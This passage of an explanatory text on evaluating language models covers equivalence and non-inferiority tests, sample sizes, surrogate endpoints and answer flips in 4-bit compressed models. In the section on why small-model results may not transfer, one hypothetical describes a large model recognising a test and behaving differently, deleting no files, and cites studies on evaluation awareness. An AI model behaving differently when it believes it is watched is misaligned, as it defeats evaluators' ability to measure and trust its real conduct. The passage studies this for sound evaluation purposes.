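The value 1.645 cuts off 5% in one tail of the normal distribution. With a margin of 5 points, the researcher's 500 questions give test statistics of (2 + 5)/1.67 = 4.2 and (2 − 5)/1.67 = −1.8. Both are further from zero than 1.645, and the larger p-value is 0.036, so the prompts are equivalent within ±5 points on this model. With a margin of 2 points, the second statistic is zero and p = 0.5, so the test does not show equivalence.

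Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −M and +M gives the same answer as running both tests, because both reject when it does. Her 90% interval runs from about −0.75 to +4.75, which fits inside ±5 but not inside ±2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error in one tail. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence still stays at 5% or less, because the true difference can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once.

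With 500 questions and a 14% discordance rate, no result could have shown that the two prompts were equivalent within ±2 points. The 90% interval extends 2.75 points to either side of the observed difference, so it would be too wide even if the prompts tied exactly. To show equivalence with 500 questions, she would need a discordance rate below about 7.4%. At 14%, she would need at least 950 questions, and even then the prompts would have to tie almost exactly.

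### Different, equivalent, both or neither

An ordinary test shows a difference if the 95% interval excludes zero, and an equivalence test shows equivalence if the 90% interval fits inside the margin. Lakens sets out the four possible combinations of results, and the table shows each with a margin of ±2 points and a discordance rate of 14%.

| Items | Observed difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
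|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +3.0 | +2.4 to +3.6 | +2.3 to +3.7 | Different, not shown equivalent |
| 10,000 | +0.2 | −0.4 to +0.8 | −0.5 to +0.9 | Equivalent, not shown different |
| 10,000 | +1.0 | +0.4 to +1.6 | +0.3 to +1.7 | Both different and equivalent |
| 500 | +2.0 | −0.7 to +4.7 | −1.3 to +5.3 | Undecided |

"Both different and equivalent" means that there is a real difference but it is too small to matter by the chosen standard. Large benchmarks will often produce this result. The researcher's actual result is undecided at ±2 points, and she should report it as undecided.

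More data can change the conclusion even if the observed difference stays the same. In an example from Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, two groups differ in mood by 0.32 of a scale point, and differences smaller than half a point count as equivalent. With 15 people in each group, the result is inconclusive. With 200 in each group and the same averages, the difference is statistically significant, and the groups also pass the equivalence test, though only just (p = 0.048).

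In the first row of the table, "different" means only different from zero. With 2,000 questions and a lead of 2 points, the researcher's 95% interval would run from 0.4 to 3.6. She could say that A is better but not whether its advantage is large enough to matter. *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) extends TOST to cover this case by also testing whether the effect is above the margin's upper end or below its lower end. The 3-point lead in the table passes such a test because its whole interval is above 2.

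### When only one direction matters

Often a researcher only needs to know that one option is not much worse than another. For example, prompt A may be shorter and cheaper to run than prompt B, and she will switch to A if it scores less than 2 points below B. She can use a non-inferiority test, which runs only one of the two one-sided tests in an equivalence test. Here, it tests whether she can rule out that A is 2 or more points worse.

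Her 500 questions are enough to show that A is not more than 2 points worse than B, even though they left equivalence undecided at ±2 points. The lower end of the 90% interval is −0.75, well above −2, and the one-sided p-value is 0.008. If B were the cheaper prompt, she could not claim the same of B, because A might be up to 4.75 points better. She has to choose the direction for a practical reason before seeing the scores, since otherwise she could always test whichever direction the data favored.

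### Choosing the margin

The conclusion depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of ±5 points, the researcher's prompts count as equivalent, but 17 of the 40 leaderboard gaps that Kotawala examined were 5 points or less. That margin is far too wide for anyone who cares about the order of models on such a leaderboard.

The best justification for a margin comes from the decision at hand. If prompt B saves a third of the running cost and the researcher would give up 2 points of accuracy for that, her margin is 2 points. For a replication, Lakens describes setting the margin at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. Rejecting effects of that size or larger shows that the original study was too small to have reliably detected any effect that remains.

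Many researchers use a conventional margin. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* used 0.2 standard deviations, a conventional "small" effect, after finding no earlier work on what difference would be meaningful. Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin can use the smallest effect they have the resources to study with adequate power. With 500 questions and a discordance rate of 14%, this is about 4.9 points. Such a margin reflects what the test can detect, but a 4.9-point difference could still matter.

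The margin also has to be independent of the data. In *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, Campbell and Gustafson (2021) describe a researcher who looks at the 90% interval and then sets the margin just outside it. This researcher will always declare equivalence, so the declaration is not evidence of it. The researcher with the two prompts would be doing the same thing if she picked ±5 points after seeing that her interval ended at 4.75. In simulations, Campbell and Gustafson found that the rate of false claims rises with the correlation between the margin and the data.

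Campbell and Gustafson discuss advice from European drug regulators that lets researchers narrow a margin after seeing the results but not widen it. They worry that this rewards researchers for starting with a very wide margin and then narrowing it to fit them. If researchers make a claim at the narrowest margin the data allow, a second test of the same size may also have only about an even chance of confirming it.

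Fixing a margin in advance doesn't make it reasonable. Two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran met their prespecified margin of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and embolisms, but advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged the margin too generous. The FDA refused approval, partly because of concerns about liver damage. The maker of an inhaled insulin had specified no margin, but the FDA accepted a claim of non-inferiority because insulins already had a standard margin. Language-model evaluation has no standard margins, so a margin chosen late is harder to defend.

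### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing what one believes about the difference before the test, and updates it with the data. The result is a probability for any range of differences, including the range inside the margin. With a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally plausible, the researcher's 500 questions give a probability of about 96% that the true difference is within ±5 points and 49% that it is within ±2. If the discordant questions had split 35–35, the probability for ±2 points would be 77%.

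These probabilities are easier to interpret than a pair of p-values, and the 49% shows how little she knows about whether the difference falls within the narrower margin. Hoenig and Heisey found the Bayesian approach philosophically attractive but expected most data analysis to remain non-Bayesian. The approach still requires a margin, and on small test sets the choice of prior can change the probabilities considerably.

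### How many items an equivalence test needs

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, provides tables of how many items it takes to show that a compressed model is equivalent to its original. The discordance rates come from 1,707 comparisons in public item-level results (a later section discusses what these show about compression). Singh's formula is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × D/M²,

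for 80% power and a true difference of zero. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the median discordance rate was 14%, which happens to match the researcher's. The formula gives 2,164 items for a margin of ±2 points, 8,656 for ±1 and 962 for ±3.

These figures are too low for the stated power. If the true difference is zero, the observed difference can miss the margin on either side. The value 0.84 gives each of the two one-sided tests a 20% chance of failing. The two failures can't happen together when the test set is this large, so the chances add up to 40%, and the test as a whole has 60% power. For 80% power, each test may fail only 10% of the time, which requires 1.28 instead of 0.84:

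n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × D/M².

This gives about 3,000 items for ±2 points on MMLU, 12,000 for ±1 and 1,330 for ±3. Lakens's sample-size formula also halves the permitted failure rate when the true difference is zero, and Shieh (2016) states this rule in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*. Singh's appendix on the method explains why each test keeps a one-sided 5% error rate, but it doesn't discuss how the two tests share the permitted failures.

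The correction raises all of Singh's requirements by 39%. The table applies it to the median discordance rates for a margin of ±2 points.

| Benchmark | Median discordance rate | Items in Singh's table | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

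GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has 1,319 problems in its test set, enough to meet Singh's figure but not the corrected one. The correction doesn't change the order of the benchmarks or Singh's observation that the number of items needed depends on the discordance rate rather than on how hard the questions are. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, needs about a third as many items as MMLU.

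Singh's original figures are correct for a non-inferiority test, because that test is one-sided. With 2,164 MMLU items, a test of whether a compressed model is no more than 2 points worse than the original has 80% power if the two models are equally good.

The correction also reverses one of Singh's comparisons. Singh states that detecting a difference takes more items than showing equivalence at a margin of the same size. At a discordance rate of 14%, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 2,750 items, which is more than the uncorrected figure for equivalence (2,164) but less than the corrected one (3,000). The corrected order agrees with Lakens, who says that equivalence tests need slightly larger samples than ordinary tests.

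All of these figures assume that the true difference is exactly zero, which two different prompts or models will rarely achieve. If the true difference is already part of the way to the margin, the interval has to fit into the remaining gap. For a margin of ±2 points and a discordance rate of 14%, the requirements for 80% power are:

| True difference | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 0 points | about 3,000 |
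| 0.5 points | about 3,900 |
| 1 point | about 8,650 |
| 1.5 points | about 34,600 |

MMLU has 14,042 questions, but even the full set would usually be too small to show that a true difference of 1.5 points lies within the margin. Singh notes that the required number of questions grows as the true difference moves away from zero, and calls the published figures lower bounds. When the true difference is well away from zero, the test against the farther margin almost never fails, and the formula with 0.84 works if M is replaced by the distance from the true difference to the nearer margin. The formula breaks down very close to zero. For a true difference of 0.1 points, it gives about 2,400 items, fewer than for no difference at all. Lakens and Shieh therefore search numerically for the sample size in such cases.

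Uncertainty about the discordance rate affects the number of items required even more than the choice between 0.84 and 1.28. In the middle half of Singh's MMLU comparisons, the rate ranged from 9.3% to 25.9%, which moves the corrected requirement from about 2,000 items to about 5,500. Singh's rates describe compressed copies of a model, and two prompts or two unrelated models may disagree much more often, so the researcher should use a rate from her own pilot test. If her questions come in related groups, she must also multiply the result by the design effect. In the earlier example of 100 templates, the design effect was 2.2, which would raise a requirement of 3,000 items to 6,600.

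Singh advises anyone who can't run enough items to widen the margin and report it, or to report the difference with its interval without claiming equivalence. Researchers often have only these options with the small, difficult test sets that many of them use for frontier models. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, a calibration audit from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, ran into this problem on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The audit made three comparisons between ways of obtaining the model's confidence, using a fixed margin of 0.015 in the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and the actual outcome.

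All three were inconclusive. In one, which changed the sampling temperature, the interval excluded zero, so there was evidence of a difference but not enough to tell whether it was larger than the margin. The same audit did establish equivalence in another test. Some commercial services return probabilities only for a model's few most likely next tokens, and the audit tested whether this truncation affects measured calibration on multiple-choice questions. In four set-ups, truncation changed the calibration error by at most 0.00006, against a margin of 0.02. By contrast, changing the method for combining probabilities into one confidence score changed the error by 0.15 to 0.29.

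For right-or-wrong scores, 198 questions are too few for most purposes. If the two sides disagreed on 14% of the questions, the 90% interval would extend 4.4 points to either side. A margin of ±2 points would be achievable only if they disagreed on five or fewer questions, which is less than about 3%.

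## What has to hold for a small model's result to apply to a large one

Switching prompts may have one effect on the researcher's small model and another on her colleague's frontier model. Write E_S for the true effect on the small model and E_L for the true effect on the large one. Then

E_L = E_S + G,

where G is the gap between the two effects. In the earlier table of Gemma results, the gap was the −6 in the bottom right cell.

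More questions reduce only the error in her estimate of E_S, the small model's effect. Suppose that, for changes of this kind, the gap between the two models' effects varies around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 500 questions, her standard error is 1.67 points. If she uses the small model's effect as an estimate of the large model's, her typical error is √(1.67² + 3²), or 3.4 points. With 50,000 questions, a hundred times as many, the standard error falls to 0.17 points, but the typical error falls only by about an eighth, to 3.0 points.

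### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues distinguish four kinds of validity. Two of them, statistical and external validity, came up earlier. The other two are:

- Internal validity: the estimate reflects a real causal effect of the change.
- Construct validity: the change and the outcome in the experiment are the ones the research question is about.

A researcher comparing prompts can easily secure internal validity, because she can hold everything else fixed. She would lose it if, for instance, she updated her software between the two runs. Construct validity is harder to keep. If she cuts a 30-page prompt to two pages so that it fits in her laptop's memory, she is testing a different change from the one her colleague would make. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research. Experimenters often train a finished model several times on private text, as a cheap substitute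 for including the text once in the original training. Repetition helps a model memorise, so these experiments tend to overestimate how much a model would leak if it had seen the text only once.

Controlled experiments on small models can have good statistical and internal validity, which leaves external validity, the step to the target, as the main threat. König and colleagues define it, for a small model's recipe ψ′ and a target's recipe ψ, as

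τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′),

which is the same as G = 0. Their conclusion that small models alone cannot establish transfer follows from this equation, because any result on the small model is compatible with any value of the target's effect.

Most decisions don't require the small and large models to give identical results, and a predictable difference does no harm. For example, the best learning rate usually falls as models grow, so developers fit a formula, called a scaling law, to this trend and extrapolate it. König and colleagues cite one developer who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with a thousandth of the compute. They also cite several reports that such formulas fail when the mix of training data changes, as it does between a researcher's laptop model and a frontier model.

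### Why the gap can be large

A small model may score no better than chance, which can hide an effect that appears on a large model. For example, an evaluation might compare two prompts on questions with four options. A model that knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4. If the questions are far too hard for the small model, k is zero with either prompt and it scores 25% both times. If the better prompt raises k from 40% to 50% on the large model, that model's score rises by 7.5 points, from 55% to 62.5%.

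A prompt that helps a small model has little room to help a large model that already scores near the maximum. If the prompt lifts the small model from 70% to 78% and the large model already scores 97%, the large model can gain at most 3 points. The size of the gap between the two effects depends partly on the units. A prompt that multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.5 raises a score of 50% to 60%, 90% to 93.1%, and 98% to 98.7%. The effect on the odds is the same in all three cases, but the gain shrinks from 10 percentage points to 0.7. Anyone who claims that an effect transfers should therefore choose the units before comparing the models.

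Some changes only help a model with a particular ability. Adding a long reference document to the prompt does not help a model that cannot find the relevant paragraph. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes such a limit in small models working as agents, which act by issuing commands to other software. In 18% of their actions, the models wrote prose where the software expected a command. One model, for example, wrote that it had cancelled a meeting without issuing the command. The paper attributes this to the limited capability of a half-billion-parameter model. Such a limit restricts how much improving the surrounding software can help.

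The paper's main subject is a different fault, a tendency to repeat a command that has just failed. In every model family tested, larger models showed this tendency less and benefited less from the remedies. The largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the paper gives no estimate of the size at which the benefit would vanish. Other effects grow with size. In *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026), the gain from one change to the training data was larger at 1.3 billion parameters than at 137 million.

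Two models can also differ in post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, refuse some requests or reason before answering. An instruction to work step by step may greatly help a small model that normally answers at once, but do nothing for a large model whose post-training already makes it reason at length. Even models of similar size can respond differently to the same wording. *Spurious Prompts* (2026), which searched for irrelevant text that changes a model's performance, found that prompts discovered on one 7-billion-parameter model mostly transferred poorly to other models.

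A small model's result can fail to apply to a large one simply because of output format. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, asked 11 models to classify 400 items and scored the replies by searching for keywords. The smallest Llama 3.2 model, with 1 billion parameters, gave a usable reply on only 60% of the items, while all nine Qwen and Gemma models did so on every item. Suppose a small model is right on half of its usable replies, and adding "answer with one word" to the end of the prompt raises the usable share from 60% to 100%. If unusable replies count as wrong, its score rises from 30% to 50%, even though it is still right on only half of its usable replies. A large model that already gave usable replies on every item would gain nothing from the change. Manek avoided this distortion by leaving unusable replies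 out of the accuracy figures. But when two prompts are compared, leaving them out can mean that each prompt is scored on a different set of items, so the comparison is no longer paired.

Finally, a large model may be better at recognising that it is being tested, and may behave differently when it does. Suppose prompt A warns against deleting files without permission and prompt B does not. The small model deletes fewer files with prompt A. The large model recognises the test and deletes nothing with either prompt, so the warning appears to have no effect on it. Testing the large model directly would not fully solve this problem, because the warning might still matter when the model is doing real work.

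The evidence that larger models are better at recognizing tests is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) argues that this ability rises predictably with size, based on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Manek tested more sizes within each family and disputes this. When asked directly whether an item came from a test or from real use, Gemma 2 was right 77% of the time with 2 billion parameters, 61% with 9 billion and 51% (about chance) with 27 billion. The six Qwen 2.5 models showed no steady trend. Manek's largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models. But they show that it isn't safe to assume a smooth trend between a small model and a large one, even within a family.

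### Why null results are especially exposed

If a small model cannot use the information that a change adds, it will show no effect, whether the change would be useless to the large model or raise its score by 10 points. A gain on the small model is more informative, because it shows that at least one model can use the change.

A gain on the small model can be much stronger evidence than a null result. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all changes of some kind help the frontier model, and that the small model shows a gain for 40% of the changes that help and 10% of those that don't. A gain on the small model then raises the probability that a change helps the frontier model from 50% to 80%, while a null result lowers it only to 40%. A researcher who discards every change that shows no gain on the small model would lose 60% of the changes that help the frontier model.

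An equivalence test on the small model doesn't solve this problem. It can show that the effect on the small model is within a fraction of a point of zero, but a model that doesn't respond to the change at all will pass easily.

If prompt A adds a reference document and the small model's score doesn't rise, the researcher can check whether the model is able to use such a document at all by trying one that states the answer in its first line. If the score still doesn't rise, the original null result is not evidence about the large model. If it does rise, the null result is slightly better evidence, although a model that can copy an answer from the first line may still be unable to work one out from information deeper in the document.

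### Running both conditions on both models

The direct test of transfer is to run both prompts on both models with the same questions, calculate the gap for each question, and compute the estimate and its standard error as in any paired comparison.

Suppose each model answers the researcher's 500 questions and each effect has a standard error of 1.67 points. If the errors are uncorrelated, the standard error of the gap is

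√(1.67² + 1.67²) = 2.36 points,

and the 95% interval extends about 4.6 points to either side. Even if prompt A led by exactly 2 points on both models, the data would be compatible with a true gap of 4 points in either direction. Because both models answer the same questions, their errors may be positively correlated, which would help. With a correlation of 0.3, the interval would extend 3.9 points to either side.

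Detecting a difference between two models' effects takes far more data than detecting one model's effect. Subtracting one effect from the other doubles the variance, which doubles the number of items needed. If the difference is half the size of the effect, the standard error must also be half as large, which takes four times as many items, for a total of eight times as many. At a discordance rate of 14%, detecting a 2-point effect takes about 2,750 items, while detecting a 1-point difference between two models' effects takes about 22,000. Showing that the difference lies within ±2 points takes about 6,000 items if the true difference is zero, twice as many as the equivalent claim about one model's effect.

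Two models can differ in whether an effect is statistically significant without there being clear evidence that the size of the effect differs between them. Suppose prompt A leads by 4 points on the small model and by 2 points on the large one, each with an interval of ±3.3 points. Only the small model's effect is statistically significant, but the estimated gap between the effects is −2 points, with an interval from −6.6 to +2.6. The data therefore show neither that the models differ nor that the effect transferred.

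Once an evaluator has run both prompts on the target model, they no longer need the small model to choose between the prompts. The direct test is therefore mainly useful for building a record for judging later changes.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem. A trial that measures survival can take many years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint that they can observe sooner, such as tumour shrinkage. A surrogate's correlation with survival is not enough to justify using it, because a treatment could improve the surrogate without prolonging life.

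*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) separates two kinds of correlation between a surrogate and a final outcome. In a correlation across patients, those who do well on the surrogate also do well on the final outcome. In a correlation across trials, treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the final outcome. Only correlation across trials lets researchers predict a treatment's effect on the final outcome from its effect on the surrogate.

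A surrogate outcome can predict how patients fare but be a poor guide to how much a treatment helps them. In data from 12 trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients who received drugs before surgery, those with no cancer left in the removed tissue had less than half the rate of relapse and other adverse events seen in the rest. Yet the treatments' effects on this surrogate explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on event-free survival (95% interval 0 to 25%). For drugs that target the HER2 protein, effects on a different surrogate, disease-free survival, explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival (67 to 100%).

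Buyse and colleagues explain that other factors can influence both the surrogate and the final outcome. A patient with a less advanced tumour tends to do better on the surrogate and to live longer, whatever the treatment. With language models, question difficulty similarly affects the results of both the small and the large model. Suppose the two models answer 500 questions with each of two prompts. With either prompt, both models get the same 300 right and the same 150 wrong. On the remaining 50, the small model gets 35 right with prompt A and 15 with prompt B, while the large model gets 15 right with A and 35 with B. The models agree on at least 90% of the questions with either prompt, but prompt A scores 4 points higher than B on the small model and 4 points lower on the large one.

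Prentice's strict definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) requires a surrogate to provide a valid test of whether the treatment has any effect on the true endpoint. The surrogate must "capture" the whole relationship between the treatment and the true endpoint, so that once the surrogate's history is known, knowing the treatment adds no information about the true endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls these criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. It also describes a later approach that requires causal necessity, meaning that a treatment can affect the true outcome only if it also affects the surrogate. A null result on a small model carries over to a large one only if this requirement holds, and it does not hold when the small model can't use a change that the large model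 can.

Relying on a surrogate can even get the direction of an effect wrong. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. Something like this happened with two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death after a heart attack. In a trial of 1,498 patients, 63 of those taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of those taking a placebo.

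*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

1. Better values of the surrogate go with better outcomes.
2. The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, or at least never downwards.
3. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

Researchers can check the second condition with the surrogate alone. Checking the third requires outcomes for both treated and untreated patients, just as measuring the gap between two models requires results from the target model. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives conditions that researchers can test with observed data, but those data must also include the primary outcome.

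The analogy with medicine has a limit that weakens the case for small models. A good surrogate in medicine can lie on the causal path from treatment to outcome, since a drug may prolong life by shrinking a tumour. A prompt doesn't affect a frontier model by way of a laptop model, so there is no causal mechanism to support Prentice's criterion here, and the evidence has to come from the equivalent of correlation across trials. Buyse and colleagues note that such a correlation is useful for prediction even if the surrogate is not on the causal path.

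### Predicting from past changes

*A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) describes using past medical trials to validate a surrogate and to predict a treatment's effect on the final outcome. For language models, the equivalent of a trial is a change that someone has tested on both the small model and the large one. From a set of these changes, an evaluator can estimate how the effects on the two models are related, then use a new change's effect on the small model to predict its effect on the large one.

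Suppose 12 past changes fit the line

E_L = 0.8 × E_S,

and the effects measured on the large model scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A new change gains 4 points on the small model, which happens to be the average of the past effects. The best guess for the large model is a gain of 3.2 points. The 95% prediction interval, which has to allow for the scatter of a single new change as well as for uncertainty about the line, extends

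2.23 × 1.5 × √(1 + 1/12) = 3.5 points

to either side, so it runs from −0.3 to +6.7. (The 2.23 replaces 1.96 because there are only 12 changes.) The interval for the line itself extends less than 1 point to either side at this value, and quoting it instead would make the prediction look far too certain.

Medical statisticians run the same calculation in reverse to find the surrogate threshold effect, which *Evaluation of Minimal Residual Disease as a Surrogate for Progression-Free Survival* (2026) defines as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. In the example, this threshold is about 4.4 points. If the small model gained less than that, it would be unclear whether the large model would improve or get worse, even if the researcher had measured the small model's gain perfectly.

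An evaluator who cares only about direction can count how often the signs agreed. If they agreed for 9 of 12 past changes, the agreement rate is 75%, but its exact 95% interval runs from about 43% to 95%. The record is therefore compatible with a surrogate no better than a coin toss. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points on either side would take some 70 changes. Running more questions for each of the 12 would measure those effects better but would not add any changes to the count. (Later sections report measured rates of agreement for training decisions and for finished models.)

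Noise in the measured effects makes a surrogate look worse than it is. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) distinguishes the true effects in each trial, which nobody observes, from the estimated ones. If the errors on the two models are independent, the correlation between the estimated effects is the true correlation multiplied by

√(R_S × R_L),

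where R, the reliability, is the share of the variance in the estimated effects that comes from real differences between changes. If true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and each has a standard error of 1.67, then R = 4/(4 + 2.79) = 0.59 on both models. Even if the true effects matched perfectly, the measured ones would correlate at only 0.59. With 2,000 questions per change instead of 500, the figure would be 0.85. A low correlation in a set of small tests may thus reflect the tests rather than the models.

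Using the same questions for both models can bias the correlation upwards. If the questions happen to favour prompt A on both models, both estimates rise. With an error correlation of 0.3 and the figures above, the estimated effects would have a correlation of about 0.12 even if the true effects were unrelated.

A record also has to cover the case at hand. König and colleagues point out that pooling many model families makes an average effect more precise but can hide differences between them. The average may then be wrong for the target. Similarly, Buyse and colleagues warn that past trials may not apply to a drug that works in a new way.

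Calibrations can also become outdated. Across 10 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on the time until the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, they explained 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments after progression may weaken the link by helping patients live longer once their disease has progressed. Developers replace language models much faster than doctors replace cancer drugs, so an evaluator who relies on a record of past changes would have to keep testing new changes on current models.

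## Comparisons of one model with its compressed copy

A compressed copy of a model is the closest surrogate for the original, because the two share the same training, including post-training, and have the same number of parameters. A researcher makes this substitution whenever she downloads a 4-bit file of an 8-billion-parameter model and reports her result under the model's published name.

### How 4-bit compression works

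A parameter stored at 16 bits can take about 65,000 values, but at 4 bits it can take only 16. Quantisation software therefore divides the parameters into small groups and gives each group its own scale. If the 16 values for one group run from −0.08 to 0.07 in steps of 0.01, a parameter of 0.0234 becomes 0.02.

Two common compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, limit the error from rounding by using a calibration sample, a small amount of text run through the original model. GPTQ rounds the parameters in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. AWQ uses the sample to find the parameters that matter most to the model's output, and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision.

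### Changed answers behind similar scores

Developers usually defend a compressed model by showing that its benchmark scores are close to the original's. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues also counted "flips", the questions that only one of the two versions gets right. The share of all questions that flip is the discordance rate between the two versions. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) traces a similar measure to 2021 work on BERT, an older language model.

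The compressed models' scores stayed within about 2 points of the original models' across six quantisation schemes and seven tasks, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, which kept 8 bits per parameter, caused few flips. Larger models generally had fewer flips, though Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters still flipped on 3% to 8% of questions at 4 bits.

Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel because compression changes a larger share of a model's wrong answers than of its right ones. A small rounding error can swap two options when the model is almost undecided between them, and models are more often undecided on questions they get wrong. On MMLU, 4-bit GPTQ changed 9.3% of Llama 2 7B's right answers and 15.3% of its wrong ones. Suppose such a model starts with 500 right answers out of 1,000, and 40% of its changed wrong answers become right. It loses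 47 right answers and gains 31, so its score drops by only 1.6 points although 78 answers have switched between right and wrong.

Singh found the same pattern in the 1,707 public comparisons used for the sample-size tables discussed earlier. The models in these comparisons had 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median discordance rate was 12.0%, about five times the median accuracy difference of 2.2 points. The two versions had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right. The most extreme case was an MMLU subject with 198 questions, where 34 right answers became wrong and 34 wrong ones became right.

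The ratio of five between the discordance rate and the score difference depends partly on test size. If 12% of results change and each change is equally likely to help or hurt, chance alone typically moves the score on a 100-question test by about 2.3 points. That is almost exactly the median difference in Singh's record, where many of the tests are small. On a 10,000-question test, the same discordance rate typically moves the score by about 0.23 points, which makes the ratio about 50. A reader therefore can't use a fixed ratio to convert a score difference into a discordance rate.

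The record also mixes two generations of compressed models. In 1,398 comparisons, volunteers compressed models from around 2023, and the median discordance rate was 13.7%. The other 309 comparisons cover one vendor's compressed versions of Llama 3.1, and their median was 4.8%. Compression methods have probably improved, but the newer group also includes much larger models, which tend to have lower discordance rates. In both groups, most comparisons showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within ±2 points.

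### What published claims of equivalence report

Singh also examined 17 published claims that a compressed model performs about as well as its original, taken from papers on compression methods, model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with a model) and vendors' documentation. One did not meet Singh's rule for inclusion. None of the other 16 included a numerical margin set in advance. Ten used words such as "negligible", and six gave a measured result instead. None came with item-level results for the tasks behind it, so outsiders can't run the paired test.

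Most of the evaluations were nevertheless fairly large. Eleven of the claims gave enough information for Singh to check the sample size, using discordance rates estimated from the public record. Ten had more items than Singh's formula requires for a margin of ±2 points. The exception was the original GPTQ paper, which used 1,838 items when the formula requires 2,010. Correcting the formula for 80% power, as described earlier, raises that requirement to about 2,780 and might mean that some of the other ten also had too few items. Singh does not call any of the claims false.

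### Choosing between two compression methods

Singh tested whether changing the calibration sample changes which of two compression methods, GPTQ or AWQ, performs better. Singh used both methods to compress four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, to 4 bits, and tested each model on MMLU and GSM8K, for eight combinations of model and benchmark. Singh did this with five calibration samples from the same collection of web text, giving both methods the same sample each time. In 5 of the 8 combinations, the method that won with one sample lost with another.

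The accuracy gap between the GPTQ and AWQ versions was smallest for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. Averaged over the five samples, GPTQ scored 74.28% on 1,000 problems and AWQ scored 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. But the two versions differed in correctness on 17.66% of the results, with 9.12% right only under GPTQ and 8.54% right only under AWQ. This discordance rate was about 30 times the gap, and the median ratio for the eight combinations was 12.7.

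Singh suggests that flips cancel more completely between two compressed copies than between a copy and its original. The ratios are weak evidence for this, because larger tests produce larger ratios anyway, and the experiment used 1,000 problems from GSM8K but 14,042 questions from MMLU.

A reversal among five samples is also likely to occur by chance. If the two methods were equally good and each sample favoured one at random, 94% of combinations would show a reversal. The reversals therefore show that the gaps between the methods are small compared with the variation between samples, which may itself be small. Three of the five were on GSM8K, where Singh acknowledges that 1,000 problems were too few to resolve most of the gaps.

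The MMLU results are better evidence that the calibration sample matters. GPTQ's score on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 varied by 6.4 points between calibration samples, far more than the choice of questions would explain. Averaging over samples made the winner more consistent. When Singh resampled both the calibration runs and the questions, the winner on average score changed less than 5% of the time in six of the eight combinations.

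Earlier studies disagree about how much the choice of calibration data affects a compressed model's performance. Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, concluded that the effect can be substantial. Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, found that newer models such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were robust to the choice, even when the calibration text was random punctuation. If that is right, drawing a new sample of ordinary web text should make little difference.

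Singh replies that Paglieri and colleagues measured how much one method's score moves, not whether two methods keep their order. If two methods are nearly tied, even small movements can reverse their order. The distinction is sound, but Singh also describes each method as individually stable, which is hard to reconcile with a range of 6.4 points. The two sets of results may partly conflict, perhaps because the models and benchmarks differed.

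A ranking is more reliable when the gap is larger. At 3 bits, *Rethinking Residual Errors in Compensation-based LLM Quantization* (2026) found that its own method beat a rival in most cases across four sets of calibration data. Singh's experiment also doesn't cover every local copy, since most 4-bit files for llama.cpp and Ollama use other rounding schemes.

### Extracting the answer

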